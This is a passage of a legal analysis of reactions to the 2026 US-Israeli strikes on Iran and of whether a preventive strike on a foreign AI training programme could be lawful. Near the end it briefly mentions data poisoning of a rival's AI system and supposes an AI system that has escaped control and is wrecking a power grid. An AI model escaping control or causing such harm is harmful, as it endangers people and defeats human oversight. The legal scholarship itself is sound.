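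Belgium's position is easy to misclassify. Dialogue Initiatives' *A War Without Rules* lists it with Switzerland, Italy, Norway and Spain as explicitly condemning the strikes as illegal. But according to ECFR, the foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, suggested that the war's illegality had to be weighed against "the principle of reality", and that the attack was justified for global security. He seems to have conceded that the attack was unlawful without condemning it.

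Merz took a similar line. He thought it inappropriate to lecture allies, and asked what to do "when international law clearly reaches its limits". The question makes sense only if the law did not permit the attack, so it hardly supports a wider reading of self-defence. TRT World's *US-Israeli war on Iran violates international law, German parliamentary study says* (2026) reports that legal experts working for the German parliament found the war unlawful "according to prevailing opinion". The experts wrote at the request of an opposition party and did not speak for the government.

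Canada gave the strongest political support, in almost the same words as Australia. Prime Minister Mark Carney backed US action to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon but offered no legal argument. By 6 March, Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) was listing Canada among the governments that had "belatedly" begun to defend the international legal order.

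These governments' statements of support from the first days cannot show that they accepted the ongoing armed conflict theory, because the United States had offered little legal argument and had not yet explained that theory. It did not send its Article 51 letter until 10 March, and Brian Finucane concluded in Just Security that the letter identified no legal basis for the war. Rubinstein published his memorandum six weeks after the letter.

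Many governments, including ones across the Middle East, condemned Iran's retaliation but said nothing directly about the first strikes, as Fortune (2026) noted on the first day. Iran was bombing several Gulf states, so they had an obvious reason to address the retaliation first. Some countries in the region had also tried to talk the United States out of attacking, so their silence is poor evidence that they thought the attack lawful.

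The African Union Commission's reaction is harder to explain. Okumu (2026), in *The African Union's Crisis of Consistency*, compares two statements by its chairperson. The first, on 28 February, called for restraint and respect for the Charter without saying who had broken it. The second condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states as a "clear violation of sovereignty and territorial integrity". Okumu rightly objects that the same standard should have applied to the attack on Iran. The first statement also fits poorly with the Union's 2024 preference for a restrictive reading of self-defence.

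In March the Security Council condemned Iran's retaliation in a resolution that did not mention the American and Israeli attack. *A World Divided*, published by India's World, reports that Russia and China did not veto it and that a Russian draft calling on all parties to stop fighting failed. The resolution does not mean that the Council approved of the first strikes. A government could have voted for it simply because Iran had bombed countries that had not attacked it, and the United States could have vetoed any text that criticised its own actions.

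### Britain's legal summary

Britain gave a legal argument for joining part of the fighting without endorsing the attack that started it. It had refused a US request to use British bases for that attack. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) cites British media reports that the Attorney General had advised against agreeing because it could make Britain complicit in an unlawful act. Under the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression, a state can commit aggression by letting another state use its territory for an aggressive attack.

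On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, allowed American forces to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", to destroy missiles that Iran was using against other countries in the region. In its legal summary, the UK Government (2026) said that it was defending itself and regional allies who had asked for help. It said it could use or support force where this was "the only feasible means to deal with an ongoing armed attack" and was necessary and proportionate. It was referring to Iran's bombardment of countries that had "not been involved in hostilities from the outset".

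The summary does not use the word "imminent". Iranian missiles were already landing, so Britain did not need the contextual reading of imminence it had adopted in 2017. The government did not say that the United States and Israel had been entitled to attack, and it distinguished its own action from "the broader ongoing conflict between the US, Israel and Iran".

Just Security calls it "very safe to assume" that Britain considered the first strikes unlawful. Britain's refusal to allow the use of the bases naturally suggests this, but ministers avoided saying so. Starmer also gave practical reasons for his stance, including the lack of a thought-through plan and his view that a regime cannot be changed from the air. Britain therefore belongs among the states that did not publicly state a legal view of the first strikes.

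By objecting to Iran's attacks on uninvolved countries, the British summary may also leave room for the view that Iran could lawfully defend itself against the United States and Israel, which ministers would not have wanted to say openly. Just Security takes that view, arguing that Iran could strike American bases in the Gulf that were supporting the attack, but exceeded its right of self-defence when it hit airports, hotels and other civilian sites. The Gulf states deny that they let the United States launch attacks from their territory.

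The British distinction was bound to be hard to apply. Starmer wanted to destroy the missiles "at source", in storage depots as well as on launchers. In the example of states A and B, the depot was the hard case because B had not yet attacked. Once B is firing, A has a much better claim to bomb the missiles B is keeping for the next salvo. But Iran could fire the same missiles at the Gulf states, Israel or American forces, and the British permission covered only the defence of regional allies. As Chatham House points out, American pilots might find it hard to accept that they could destroy weapons threatening the Gulf but not those threatening their comrades.

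Haque makes a more basic objection in Just Security, arguing that destroying the missiles was not the only way to stop the threat, since Britain could have pressed the United States to end the war. This argument is strong against the United States, which could have stopped its own attack, but weaker against the Gulf states, which could not stop either side and needed protection in the meantime. Haque thinks Britain should have helped them without helping the United States, which he regards as the aggressor.

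On 2 March a drone hit the runway at RAF Akrotiri, a British sovereign base in Cyprus. This gave Britain a possible claim to defend its own territory, though it is doubtful that one drone strike would justify extensive operations inside Iran. Britain's main argument remained the defence of the Gulf states, which could justify bombing Iran only while Iran's armed attack on them continued. Rubinstein later relied instead on an ongoing armed *conflict*, which he thought could continue through months of ceasefire.

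## Do repeated claims by powerful states change the law?

Even a powerful state cannot change international law just by repeating a claim. Other states have to accept the claim as law, and too few have accepted a wider meaning of "imminent", let alone a right of preventive self-defence. But the ban on force also depends on governments objecting when a state breaks it, and many Western governments did not object when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026.

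The ban on the use of force binds states under both custom and the UN Charter, and at least part of it is a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside by agreement. Custom, treaties and peremptory norms each change in a different way.

### New custom

The usual guide to custom is the UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which annexes conclusions by the International Law Commission. A new customary rule needs a general practice that states follow "with a sense of legal right or obligation". The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not be old.

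According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a customary rule needs "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection", both among states that engage in a practice and among those that react to it. The practice of "specially affected" states matters most, but the Commission says this does not mean powerful ones. On foreign investment, for example, one must consider the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. By analogy, a rule on first strikes would need the acceptance of states likely to be struck. Syria, Iraq and Iran have all protested against strikes on their territory.

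Contextual imminence is the strongest candidate for an emerging rule, because the United States, Britain and Australia have each endorsed it in a considered public statement. To show that it has become law, its supporters would also need similar statements from governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and examples of strikes that those governments accepted as lawful on that basis. States disagree about imminence at least as much as they once did about a ten-mile limit at sea. The Commission recalls that the International Court of Justice refused to treat that limit as a general rule because some states had adopted it and others had adopted a different one.

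Preventive self-defence is much further from becoming customary law. Even the United States has claimed it only intermittently, and the Commission gives less weight to a state's practice when it varies. If such a rule did form, it would not bind a state that had objected clearly and persistently while it was forming, and Mexico is a strong candidate for that exemption.

### Reinterpreting Article 51

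States could also agree on a wider meaning of the Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" without changing the words. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what a treaty means. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) says that such agreement requires a common understanding which the parties, of which the Charter has 193, know of and accept.

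Practice shared by only some parties to a treaty is a supplementary aid to interpretation. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), an interpreter may use it but need not, mainly to confirm the treaty's meaning or to determine it when the ordinary reading is ambiguous or absurd. The American, British and Australian statements on imminence are practice of this kind. They strengthen the argument of those who already think Article 51 is ambiguous, but are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks its meaning is plain.

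The best evidence of a common understanding would be a General Assembly resolution, adopted with little or no dissent, that said Article 51 covers imminent attacks and defined "imminent". Governments could have adopted one at the 2005 World Summit but did not. In 2024 the Non-Aligned Movement declared that nobody should reinterpret the article.

Practice can clarify a treaty, but states have not generally accepted that it can amend one. Reading "occurs" to cover an attack for which crews are already fuelling the missiles may be interpretation, but reading it to cover missiles that nobody has built looks like amendment. The Assembly's text also says that parties which merely agree not to apply a treaty temporarily have taken no position on its meaning. Governments that chose to overlook the Charter in Iran's case therefore did not reinterpret it.

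### A rule that no state may contract out of

The International Law Commission (2022) defines a peremptory norm as one that only a later norm "having the same character" can modify, and it lists the ban on aggression among such norms. Lawyers dispute whether the whole ban on force is peremptory, though Kleinlein writes in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)* that most writers think it is. An ordinary customary rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm never comes into existence. To replace the norm, supporters of preventive war would need "a very large and representative majority of States", drawn from different regions, legal systems and cultures.

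This barrier applies only to formal change. Kleinlein points out that states can also reinterpret a peremptory norm, and gives the example of torture. During its "War on Terror", the United States argued for a narrower definition of torture rather than claiming a right to torture. A government can similarly affirm the ban on force while widening the meaning of "imminent" in self-defence.

Kleinlein proposes a presumption against changing peremptory norms, because they protect a society's most basic values. He also asks whether a new reading should need more acceptance the further it departs from the established one, but does not work out how such a rule would operate. Under that rule, contextual imminence would face a moderate obstacle and preventive self-defence a very large one.

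### What the Western response in 2026 meant

Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen thought the 2026 attack on Iran was unlawful but saw signs of a deeper change. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) contrasts the broad agreement among international lawyers that the attack was illegal with the mild or supportive response of many Western governments. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the attack, while Germany, Japan and New Zealand backed its aims without judging its legality.

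Shany and Cohen suggest that policymakers increasingly doubt whether international law offers a workable way to deal with the most serious threats. They argue that the Security Council had failed to restrain Iran, while the law required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent. They think this doubt may revive two older ideas. One is that force can be "illegal but legitimate", as many said of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. The other is a right of self-preservation, under which states in the nineteenth century put their own survival above ordinary legal duties. They call reviving self-preservation "highly problematic", since any state could abuse it, and would prefer international institutions to deal with threats before they become existential.

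Neither idea shows that the legal meaning of imminence has widened. Someone who calls an attack illegal but legitimate accepts that the law still forbids it. Shany and Cohen also attribute much of the sympathy to Iran's massacre of protesters and its threats against its neighbours. Those reasons for treating Iran as a special case give little support to a new rule for every state.

Dannenbaum and Hamilton (2026) replied on 9 March in *Aggression, Plain and Simple*. They read Shany and Cohen as describing "a general dissatisfaction" with the law on force, which is somewhat stronger than what Shany and Cohen had written. Dannenbaum and Hamilton's main argument is that a state can help change custom by breaking a rule only if it proposes a new one that would apply to everybody. The United States and Israel had defined no doctrine that they would let others use, and President Trump had said that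 only his "own morality" constrained him. Neither state had sought approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly. Dannenbaum and Hamilton thought the allies were either too weak to resist American threats or too attracted by the hope of a good outcome in Iran.

This argument is now partly out of date, because the State Department's April memorandum did make general legal claims, including one about "rogue" regimes. But Dannenbaum and Hamilton's test is still good. A right to attack rogues is hardly available to everyone if the attacker decides who is a rogue. The ongoing armed conflict theory is more general, but the United States would presumably not let Iran rely on it.

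They cite the ferocity of the bombing, which had killed an estimated 1,205 or more civilians, as evidence that this was not principled law-breaking. This argument is less convincing, because a government can fight brutally for a rule it sincerely believes in.

On the day of the attack, a Just Security article asked whether the Charter was at a "tipping point". Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Canada had voted that week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's violation of Article 2(4). The article warned that if these states would not apply the same rule to an ally, the rule might end up protecting only "like-minded States".

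The danger is that the ban on force falls out of use without any new rule replacing it. The ban still has wide support. O'Connell (2025) records that in March 2022, 141 states voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a violation of Article 2(4), and only five voted against. But if governments condemn only their rivals, their votes are evidence of alliances more than of legal belief. Western states are not the only ones that condemn selectively, since some governments that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion.

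### When silence counts as acceptance

Most governments say nothing about most uses of force, so anyone who claims that the law has changed has to decide what their silence means. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it. The Commission explains that the state must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to respond. A response is called for when, for example, the practice harms the state's own interests. These conditions are meant to exclude silence that has nothing to do with the law.

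Fear is an obvious cause of such silence. According to Just Security, the measures Trump had threatened or taken against those who opposed him included tariffs, the seizure of territory, invasion and the abduction of a country's leader. When Spain spoke out against the attack on Iran, he threatened it with sanctions. The Commission adds that when a state acts against its own interests, its conduct is more likely to reflect real legal belief. Spain's objection therefore deserves more weight than a cautious statement from a government that was trying to avoid retaliation.

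Silence is hard to interpret even when states are not afraid to object. In *Quantum of Silence*, a Harvard Law School study, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) conclude that silence has no default meaning in this field. They note that some states do not learn of Article 51 letters at the time, so a failure to answer one may not be deliberate. Every government knew within hours that the United States had attacked Iran, but silence at that point could not mean accepting a legal theory that the United States had not yet published.

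The Harvard study defines silence as any lack of public response to a legal position, or to conduct that reflects one. On that definition, silence can also support the narrow view of self-defence. Mexico has said in a letter to the United Nations that pre-emptive self-defence is clearly illegal, and most governments have not contradicted it. If silence after a strike means accepting the strike, silence after Mexico's letter should mean accepting Mexico's view. Yet Lewis and colleagues found that scholars who give silence legal weight do so more often than not in support of wide claims to use force.

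D'Alessandra points out that aggression breaches a duty owed to all states, and that the others must cooperate to end it and must not recognise its results as lawful. A government that stays silent may simply be neglecting its duty to cooperate, which does not make the aggression lawful, although one could argue that silence is always revealing because these duties call for a response to every act of aggression.

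### Does a bad excuse confirm the rule?

The United States and Israel have usually said that they were defending themselves. In paragraph 186 of *Nicaragua*, the ICJ explained that a customary rule can survive violations if states generally treat them as breaches. When a state breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception justifies its conduct.

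On this reasoning, the American letters to the Security Council about Soleimani in 2020 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 confirm that a state needs a legal justification for attacking another, but they do not establish the limits of self-defence. A government that calls a distant threat "imminent" accepts that the threat must be imminent, but it uses the word more loosely.

The Court dealt separately with reliance on "a novel right", which it said might help to change custom if other states shared the claim in principle. An open claim of preventive self-defence is a claim of this kind, so its effect depends on how other governments respond. The Court also distinguished legal claims from political ones. American officials had sometimes justified intervening in a country by citing its ideology or "the level of its armaments", and the Court treated these justifications as statements of policy. Canada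 and Australia's support for stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon was also a statement of policy.

In 2026 the United States took ten days to send its Article 51 letter, and the reasons it gave kept changing. Shany and Cohen note that the White House's report to Congress of 2 March did not mention an imminent attack, although Rubio spoke of an imminent threat the same day. In *Nicaragua* the Court said that a missing report may suggest that a state was not itself convinced it was acting in self-defence. A late report supports the same inference, but less strongly.

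The Court's point in paragraph 186 still holds in such a case, because it does not depend on whether the state is sincere. A government that looks for a legal defence after attacking still concedes that it needs one. But its late and changing reasons are weak evidence of what it believed at the time and a poor basis for new law, since other states cannot accept a rule without knowing what it is. The April memorandum is better evidence of the American legal position than the remarks of early March, although it came later, because the Commission gives more weight to considered statements than to those made "in the heat of the moment". The Court's reasoning would no longer apply if a powerful state stopped giving legal reasons. Trump's remark about his own morality suggests a move towards this, but his State Department still thought it worth writing the memorandum.

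### Do they only cite one another?

Naderi complains that scholars cite one another until their view looks like a rule. The same complaint could be made about the Western governments that adopt the scholars' work, and the history of Bethlehem's principles partly supports it. His private discussions with government lawyers, his article, the three governments' speeches and the 2026 memorandum all express much the same opinion, so treating them as separate evidence would count that opinion four times.

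The rules on custom remove most of this double counting, since scholars do not make law and private discussions are not relevant practice until other states know of them. That leaves the public position of three governments, which is evidence even though a scholar drafted the words, but three allies are not enough to show a general practice. Circular citation is still a serious risk because, as Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) observe in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, lawyers in government and the courts may rely more on scholarship when the law is disputed.

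The charge fits the 2026 attack on Iran less well. Most international lawyers who wrote about it, including many in the United States, opposed the American and Israeli position. Their agreement needs the same scrutiny, because these lawyers also cited one another, often within days, and a scholarly consensus is not state practice either. Dannenbaum and Hamilton open with such a consensus, but should have started with Norway and Italy, two American allies whose ministers said publicly that the attack was outside the law.

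## Would a preventive strike on a foreign AI programme be lawful under any of these standards?

Bombing another country's AI programme to stop it from building a more powerful system would be preventive self-defence, and almost certainly unlawful. It would fail the *Caroline* formula and the looser test of imminence that Britain and Australia accept. The American claim of 2002 could cover it, but other states rejected that claim. The theory of ongoing armed conflict could also cover it if the two countries had recently been fighting.

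### Why anyone would attack a data centre

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass them. Some strategists expect the first state with such a system to gain a decisive advantage, and worry that a rival will attack to prevent this.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers would hack or even bomb the data centres of any rival that raced for superintelligence, and that fear of this would discourage racing. It calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the forecast into three claims and gives a rough estimate of the probability of each: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United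 States alone had superintelligence (70 per cent), it would then do enough damage to delay the American programme by six months (60 per cent), and the United States would back down (60 per cent). Together, these estimates give about a one-in-four chance that all three claims hold.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), writing for RAND, an American research institute, were more sceptical about war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they judged its probability low in absolute terms. Delaney's figure is not directly comparable, because it includes delays that cyberattacks alone might cause. Burdette and Demelash also thought that a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Such a state would have an especially poor claim to self-defence, because it would be the stronger party attacking a weaker one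 for trying to catch up.

Other researchers propose ways to make an attack less tempting. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could try to convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It might make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or design its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest concede that a promise may mean little once the state that made it has overwhelming power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr of RAND also prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. These proposals matter legally because force is necessary only if peaceful means would not work.

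### A draft treaty that claims self-defence

The most explicit legal claim for preventive strikes on foreign AI programmes appears in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, which they think could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

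Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against another state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", if it has credible evidence that the state "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party may sabotage AI development by cyber means, seize chips or destroy equipment by military force. The article cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI".

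The law of anticipatory self-defence requires an imminent *attack*. Article XII requires only that the prohibited development be imminent or under way, so it claims a right of preventive self-defence, although it uses the word "pre-emptive".

The draft's safeguards limit how a state may carry out a strike, but they do not show that it has a right to strike. Strikes must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not seek territory or regime change. An executive council, at first the United States and China, would review each strike. Because the draft also sets numerical limits on training, outsiders could judge a strike more easily than under the American strategy of 2002, which named no threshold.

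The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite also fail to show that a preventive strike would be lawful. UN sanctions on Iran and weapons inspections in Iraq rested on Security Council decisions. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, they relied on the same disputed reading of Council resolutions as they did in 2003. No government has publicly defended Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, as lawful. The attacks on Iran in June 2025 are the closest precedent, and many states condemned them. The list of precedents for Article XII omits Osirak, the clearest case of a Council ruling on a preventive strike. Scher and colleagues write that states protect themselves "regardless of precedent", which is true but is not a legal argument.

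In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that critics who call threats of sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression. However, the Charter does not use the term "act of war", and the test under Article 51 is whether there is an armed attack.

### A training run in state B

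Suppose that states A and B are nuclear-armed rivals in AI and are at peace. A company in B has begun a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI system, at one large data centre. A's intelligence service thinks the run will finish in six weeks. It expects the new system to design better successors with little human help, so that within two years B could break through A's cyber defences and perhaps find A's missile submarines. Once the run ends, B can copy the system to dozens of other sites, leaving A no single target to destroy. A has no evidence that B plans to attack anyone. A asks B to halt the run, B refuses, and A destroys the data centre with cruise missiles, killing 40 people.

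If state A fires missiles at a company's AI facility in state B, it has used force against B and must justify it, even though the facility is privately owned. If self-defence requires an attack to have begun, A cannot claim it, because training an AI system is not a use of force. The International Court of Justice did not regard even the possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself.

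Under the *Caroline* formula, A might argue that the necessity was "instant" because its chance to act was about to disappear. But Webster required a necessity of *self-defence*, and A knew of no attack to defend itself against. A also had six weeks to try other means, such as offering mutual inspections or a pause in its own programme. One refusal does not prove that these offers would have failed.

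The attacking state would have its strongest case under the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which aimed to stop rogue states before they could threaten anyone. The attacker would still have to argue that an AI system is comparable to a weapon of mass destruction and that the target is a rogue state. It would need the same two arguments to rely on the State Department's 2026 claim about "rogue" regimes that seek nuclear weapons.

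The Chatham House test is harder to satisfy. It concerns the last chance to stop an attack by an enemy with both the intention and the capability to carry it out. B has shown no such intention and does not yet have the capability. If A waits, it might well lose its last chance to stop the system, but that would not satisfy the test.

Bethlehem wrote his factors for armed groups, but A would probably try them, as the United States did against Iran:

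- **Nature and immediacy:** the danger may be grave, but the only event six weeks away is the end of a computation.
- **Probability:** A has a forecast of how strong B will become, but none of whether B will attack.
- **Continuing pattern:** there is no armed activity, unless A counts the spying that rivals routinely do.
- **Likely scale:** an attack by a far more capable state could be enormous, if one came.
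- **Other opportunities:** A would have fewer once B had copied the system.

A can therefore rely on the last two factors and part of the first. Bethlehem also required a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack was imminent, which A lacks. A would have a much stronger case under the State Department's 2026 list, which left out probability and immediacy.

Since a private company is training the system, State A might invoke the unwilling or unable test. State B's refusal to stop the company would be good evidence that it was unwilling. But the test concerns groups that have attacked or are about to, and the company has done neither. If B's government directs the company or expects to use the system against A, then A's complaint is against B, and the test is irrelevant.

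A might add that hackers working for B have broken into its laboratories and power companies for years. Under the accumulation of events theory, a series of destructive cyberattacks might count as one armed attack, but stealing data is not force, however often B does it. The training run is not another incident in the series. Even if the earlier incidents were grave enough to count as an armed attack, A could use only the force needed to end them, and bombing this data centre would help only if B's hackers depended on it.

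The ongoing armed conflict theory would remove the need to show imminence, but A and B are at peace. If their navies had exchanged fire a year earlier and stopped under a truce, A could call the bombing a continuation of that conflict. The theory needs a time limit. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until an armistice in 1953, and no peace treaty followed, but neither government claims that it may therefore bomb the other.

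| Standard | Where A's strike fails | How A could stretch the standard |
|---|---|---|
| An attack must have begun | B has used no force | It could not |
| *Caroline* formula | No attack to defend against; time for other means | Treat the end of the training run as the "instant" |
| Security strategy of 2002 | B is not obviously a rogue state, nor an AI system a weapon of mass destruction | Easily, but other states rejected the claim itself |
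| Chatham House test | B has neither the intention nor the capability to attack | Treat the last chance to stop the system as the last chance to stop an attack |
| Bethlehem's factors | No basis for expecting an imminent attack | Let scale and lost opportunities outweigh the rest |
| Unwilling or unable test | The company has attacked nobody | Call the company a threat that B will not restrain |
| Accumulation of events | Neither training nor spying is an armed attack | Add the run to earlier cyberattacks that did real damage |
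| Ongoing armed conflict theory | A and B are at peace | Easily, if they had fought recently |

State A's threat to bomb the data centre would also be unlawful, since a state may threaten only force that it could lawfully use. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would therefore be unlawful so far as it depends on such threats.

### Which of A's fears concerns an armed attack?

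A's fear of B's "decisive power" may be a fear that B will attack. Suppose A had obtained B's plan to use the new system against A's nuclear forces as soon as it was ready. An attack would then be in preparation, and contextual imminence might allow A to strike, much as it might allow A to bomb a missile depot before B moved the missiles out of reach. A would have to show that the plan did not depend on a long series of uncertain steps after the training run. The kind of attack B intended would also matter. The National (2026) points out that lawyers have not settled when a cyberattack counts as force. A would have a good case for calling a cyberattack an armed attack if it destroyed power stations or caused many deaths, but not if it only stole military secrets.

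A may instead fear that B will become so strong that A can never again refuse its demands. Many of the strategists have this in mind, but international law does not guarantee any state its position relative to others. In paragraph 269 of *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Vattel wrote in the eighteenth century that a neighbour's growing power was not a just cause of war without some sign of a will to do harm. A loss of power may make A more vulnerable to a later attack, but so may a rival's new aircraft carriers or growing economy.

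*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the Charter does too little to regulate how states use disruptive technologies to prepare for war in peacetime. That may be right, and it would be a reason to make rules about developing such technologies, but it does not make developing them an attack.

Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with a system that nobody controls and that might kill people in both A and B. This could be the worst of these dangers, but it looks least like an armed attack, because B would not intend the harm and would suffer it too. If B ran a badly built nuclear reactor near the border, A might reasonably fear a disaster, but nobody would call the reactor an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be deliberate. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ counted against the United States the lack of proof that Iran had aimed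 the missile or the mines at American ships in particular.

The question becomes harder if such a system has already escaped and is wrecking A's power grid, but A would still have to show why it could use force against B. If B had lost control of the system, bombing the machines it ran on would be more like putting out a fire on a neighbour's land than repelling an attack by the neighbour.

### A's best argument

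A's lawyers could start from the usual reasons for making a threatened state wait: it has time to try other strategies, and it can rely on deterrence. Both reasons assume that A will still be able to defend itself later. If B's system could disable A's missiles, A would lose its deterrent and could do nothing by the time an attack was imminent. The six weeks before the training run ended would be A's last chance to defend itself, and no court could undo the harm afterwards. This is a better argument than Israel had in 2025, since Israel would still have had its own nuclear weapons if Iran had built a bomb.

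But the argument depends on four forecasts. The training run must succeed, the system must improve itself as A expects, B must gain a decisive military advantage from it, and B must then use that advantage to attack. If A put the chance of each step at 70 per cent, given the earlier ones, the chance of an attack would be about 24 per cent. Lubell's example, in which a state may act on weaker evidence because the threatened attack is nuclear, still sets the threshold at 80 per cent.

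There are good reasons to doubt some of these steps. Delaney notes that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its whole arsenal might still leave it with dozens of warheads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried about war, but cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear state's countermeasures. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Mazarr thinks that intelligence about a rival's AI is too unreliable to justify war.

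It is also hard to say when the last window would open. Delaney finds no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack, because a state can enlarge its training runs a little at a time. If State A can call each run its last chance to act, the last-window standard no longer limits when it may use force.

A single strike might not achieve much. B could continue in hardened underground sites or spread the work across many data centres. To stop B for good, A might have to bomb its data centres, chip factories and power stations repeatedly, and a campaign on that scale would be much harder to defend as proportionate. B would have suffered an actual armed attack and could use force in self-defence. Under A's argument, B could also have bombed A first if A had been ahead.

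### Could other states authorise the strike?

A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A country that never joined Scher and colleagues' agreement therefore cannot violate it by training a large AI system. That country also keeps the protection against the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and under Article 103 the coalition members' Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The coalition could not escape these limits by calling itself a regional organisation, because the Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Defence pacts such as NATO are consistent with these rules, since their members promise to help one another against an armed attack, which Article 51 already allows.

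The parties are in a different position, because a state may consent to foreign force on its own territory. B might give that consent by signing the agreement, but A would need to rely on it when B objected, and it is doubtful that a state can give up in advance its right to refuse. Article XV of the draft lets a party leave after twelve months' notice but keeps it subject to strikes afterwards, when it has plainly withdrawn its consent. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the Security Council's 2006 resolution on North Korea, which had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that resolution imposed sanctions under the Council's own powers and did not authorise force.

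Under the draft, parties also agree not to treat a proper strike as aggression. Although they can promise not to complain, no agreement between them can set aside a peremptory norm.

The Security Council, by contrast, could authorise the strike. It may decide that an AI programme threatens international peace even if no attack has occurred, and may then order inspections, impose sanctions or authorise force. The draft treaty lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that parties should normally try first. Authorisation needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China agreed to stop a third country, the other three permanent members would only have to abstain. With the Council's authority, the two states would not need to claim self-defence. If the target were China or the United States, which is the case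 that most worries the strategists, its veto would block any authorisation.

### The plea of necessity

A state that struck a foreign AI programme might concede that it had no right of self-defence and plead necessity instead. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, this plea can excuse an unlawful act that was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The peril need not be an attack, so the plea suits a state that fears an AI system nobody controls. The Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested.

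The ICJ has read "imminent" broadly when considering a plea of necessity. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, it said that a distant peril could be imminent if it was already "certain and inevitable". Hungary's plea failed because the environmental dangers it feared were too uncertain. A state that attacked a foreign AI programme would have at least as much difficulty proving what a half-trained system was going to do.

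Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, and the ban on aggression is one. The UN General Assembly's definition of aggression includes bombarding another state's territory. A could reply that one limited strike is too small to count as aggression, and that lawyers disagree about whether the ban on lesser force is peremptory. Even then, A would have to satisfy other conditions in Article 25. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and A's strike killed 40 people in B. By contrast, the crew had left the *Torrey Canyon* before Britain bombed it. A state also may not plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, as A arguably did if it was racing B to build the same kind of system.

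### Sabotage without bombs

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examines a less violent option. (Gary Corn is not Geoffrey Corn, who defended the 2026 attack on Iran.) It concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to be an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States, which rules out self-defence. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which gives a rival more to fear, but that does not make building one an attack.

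A state needs to plead self-defence only if it uses force, and Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage falls below that threshold. Their main example is data poisoning, in which one state secretly corrupts the data that another state's AI system learns from, so that the system gives wrong results. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it destroyed machinery, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. If physical destruction is the test, a state could probably corrupt a training run without using force, but if it made the cooling fail and burned out thousands of chips, it might need the same justification as for a missile strike.

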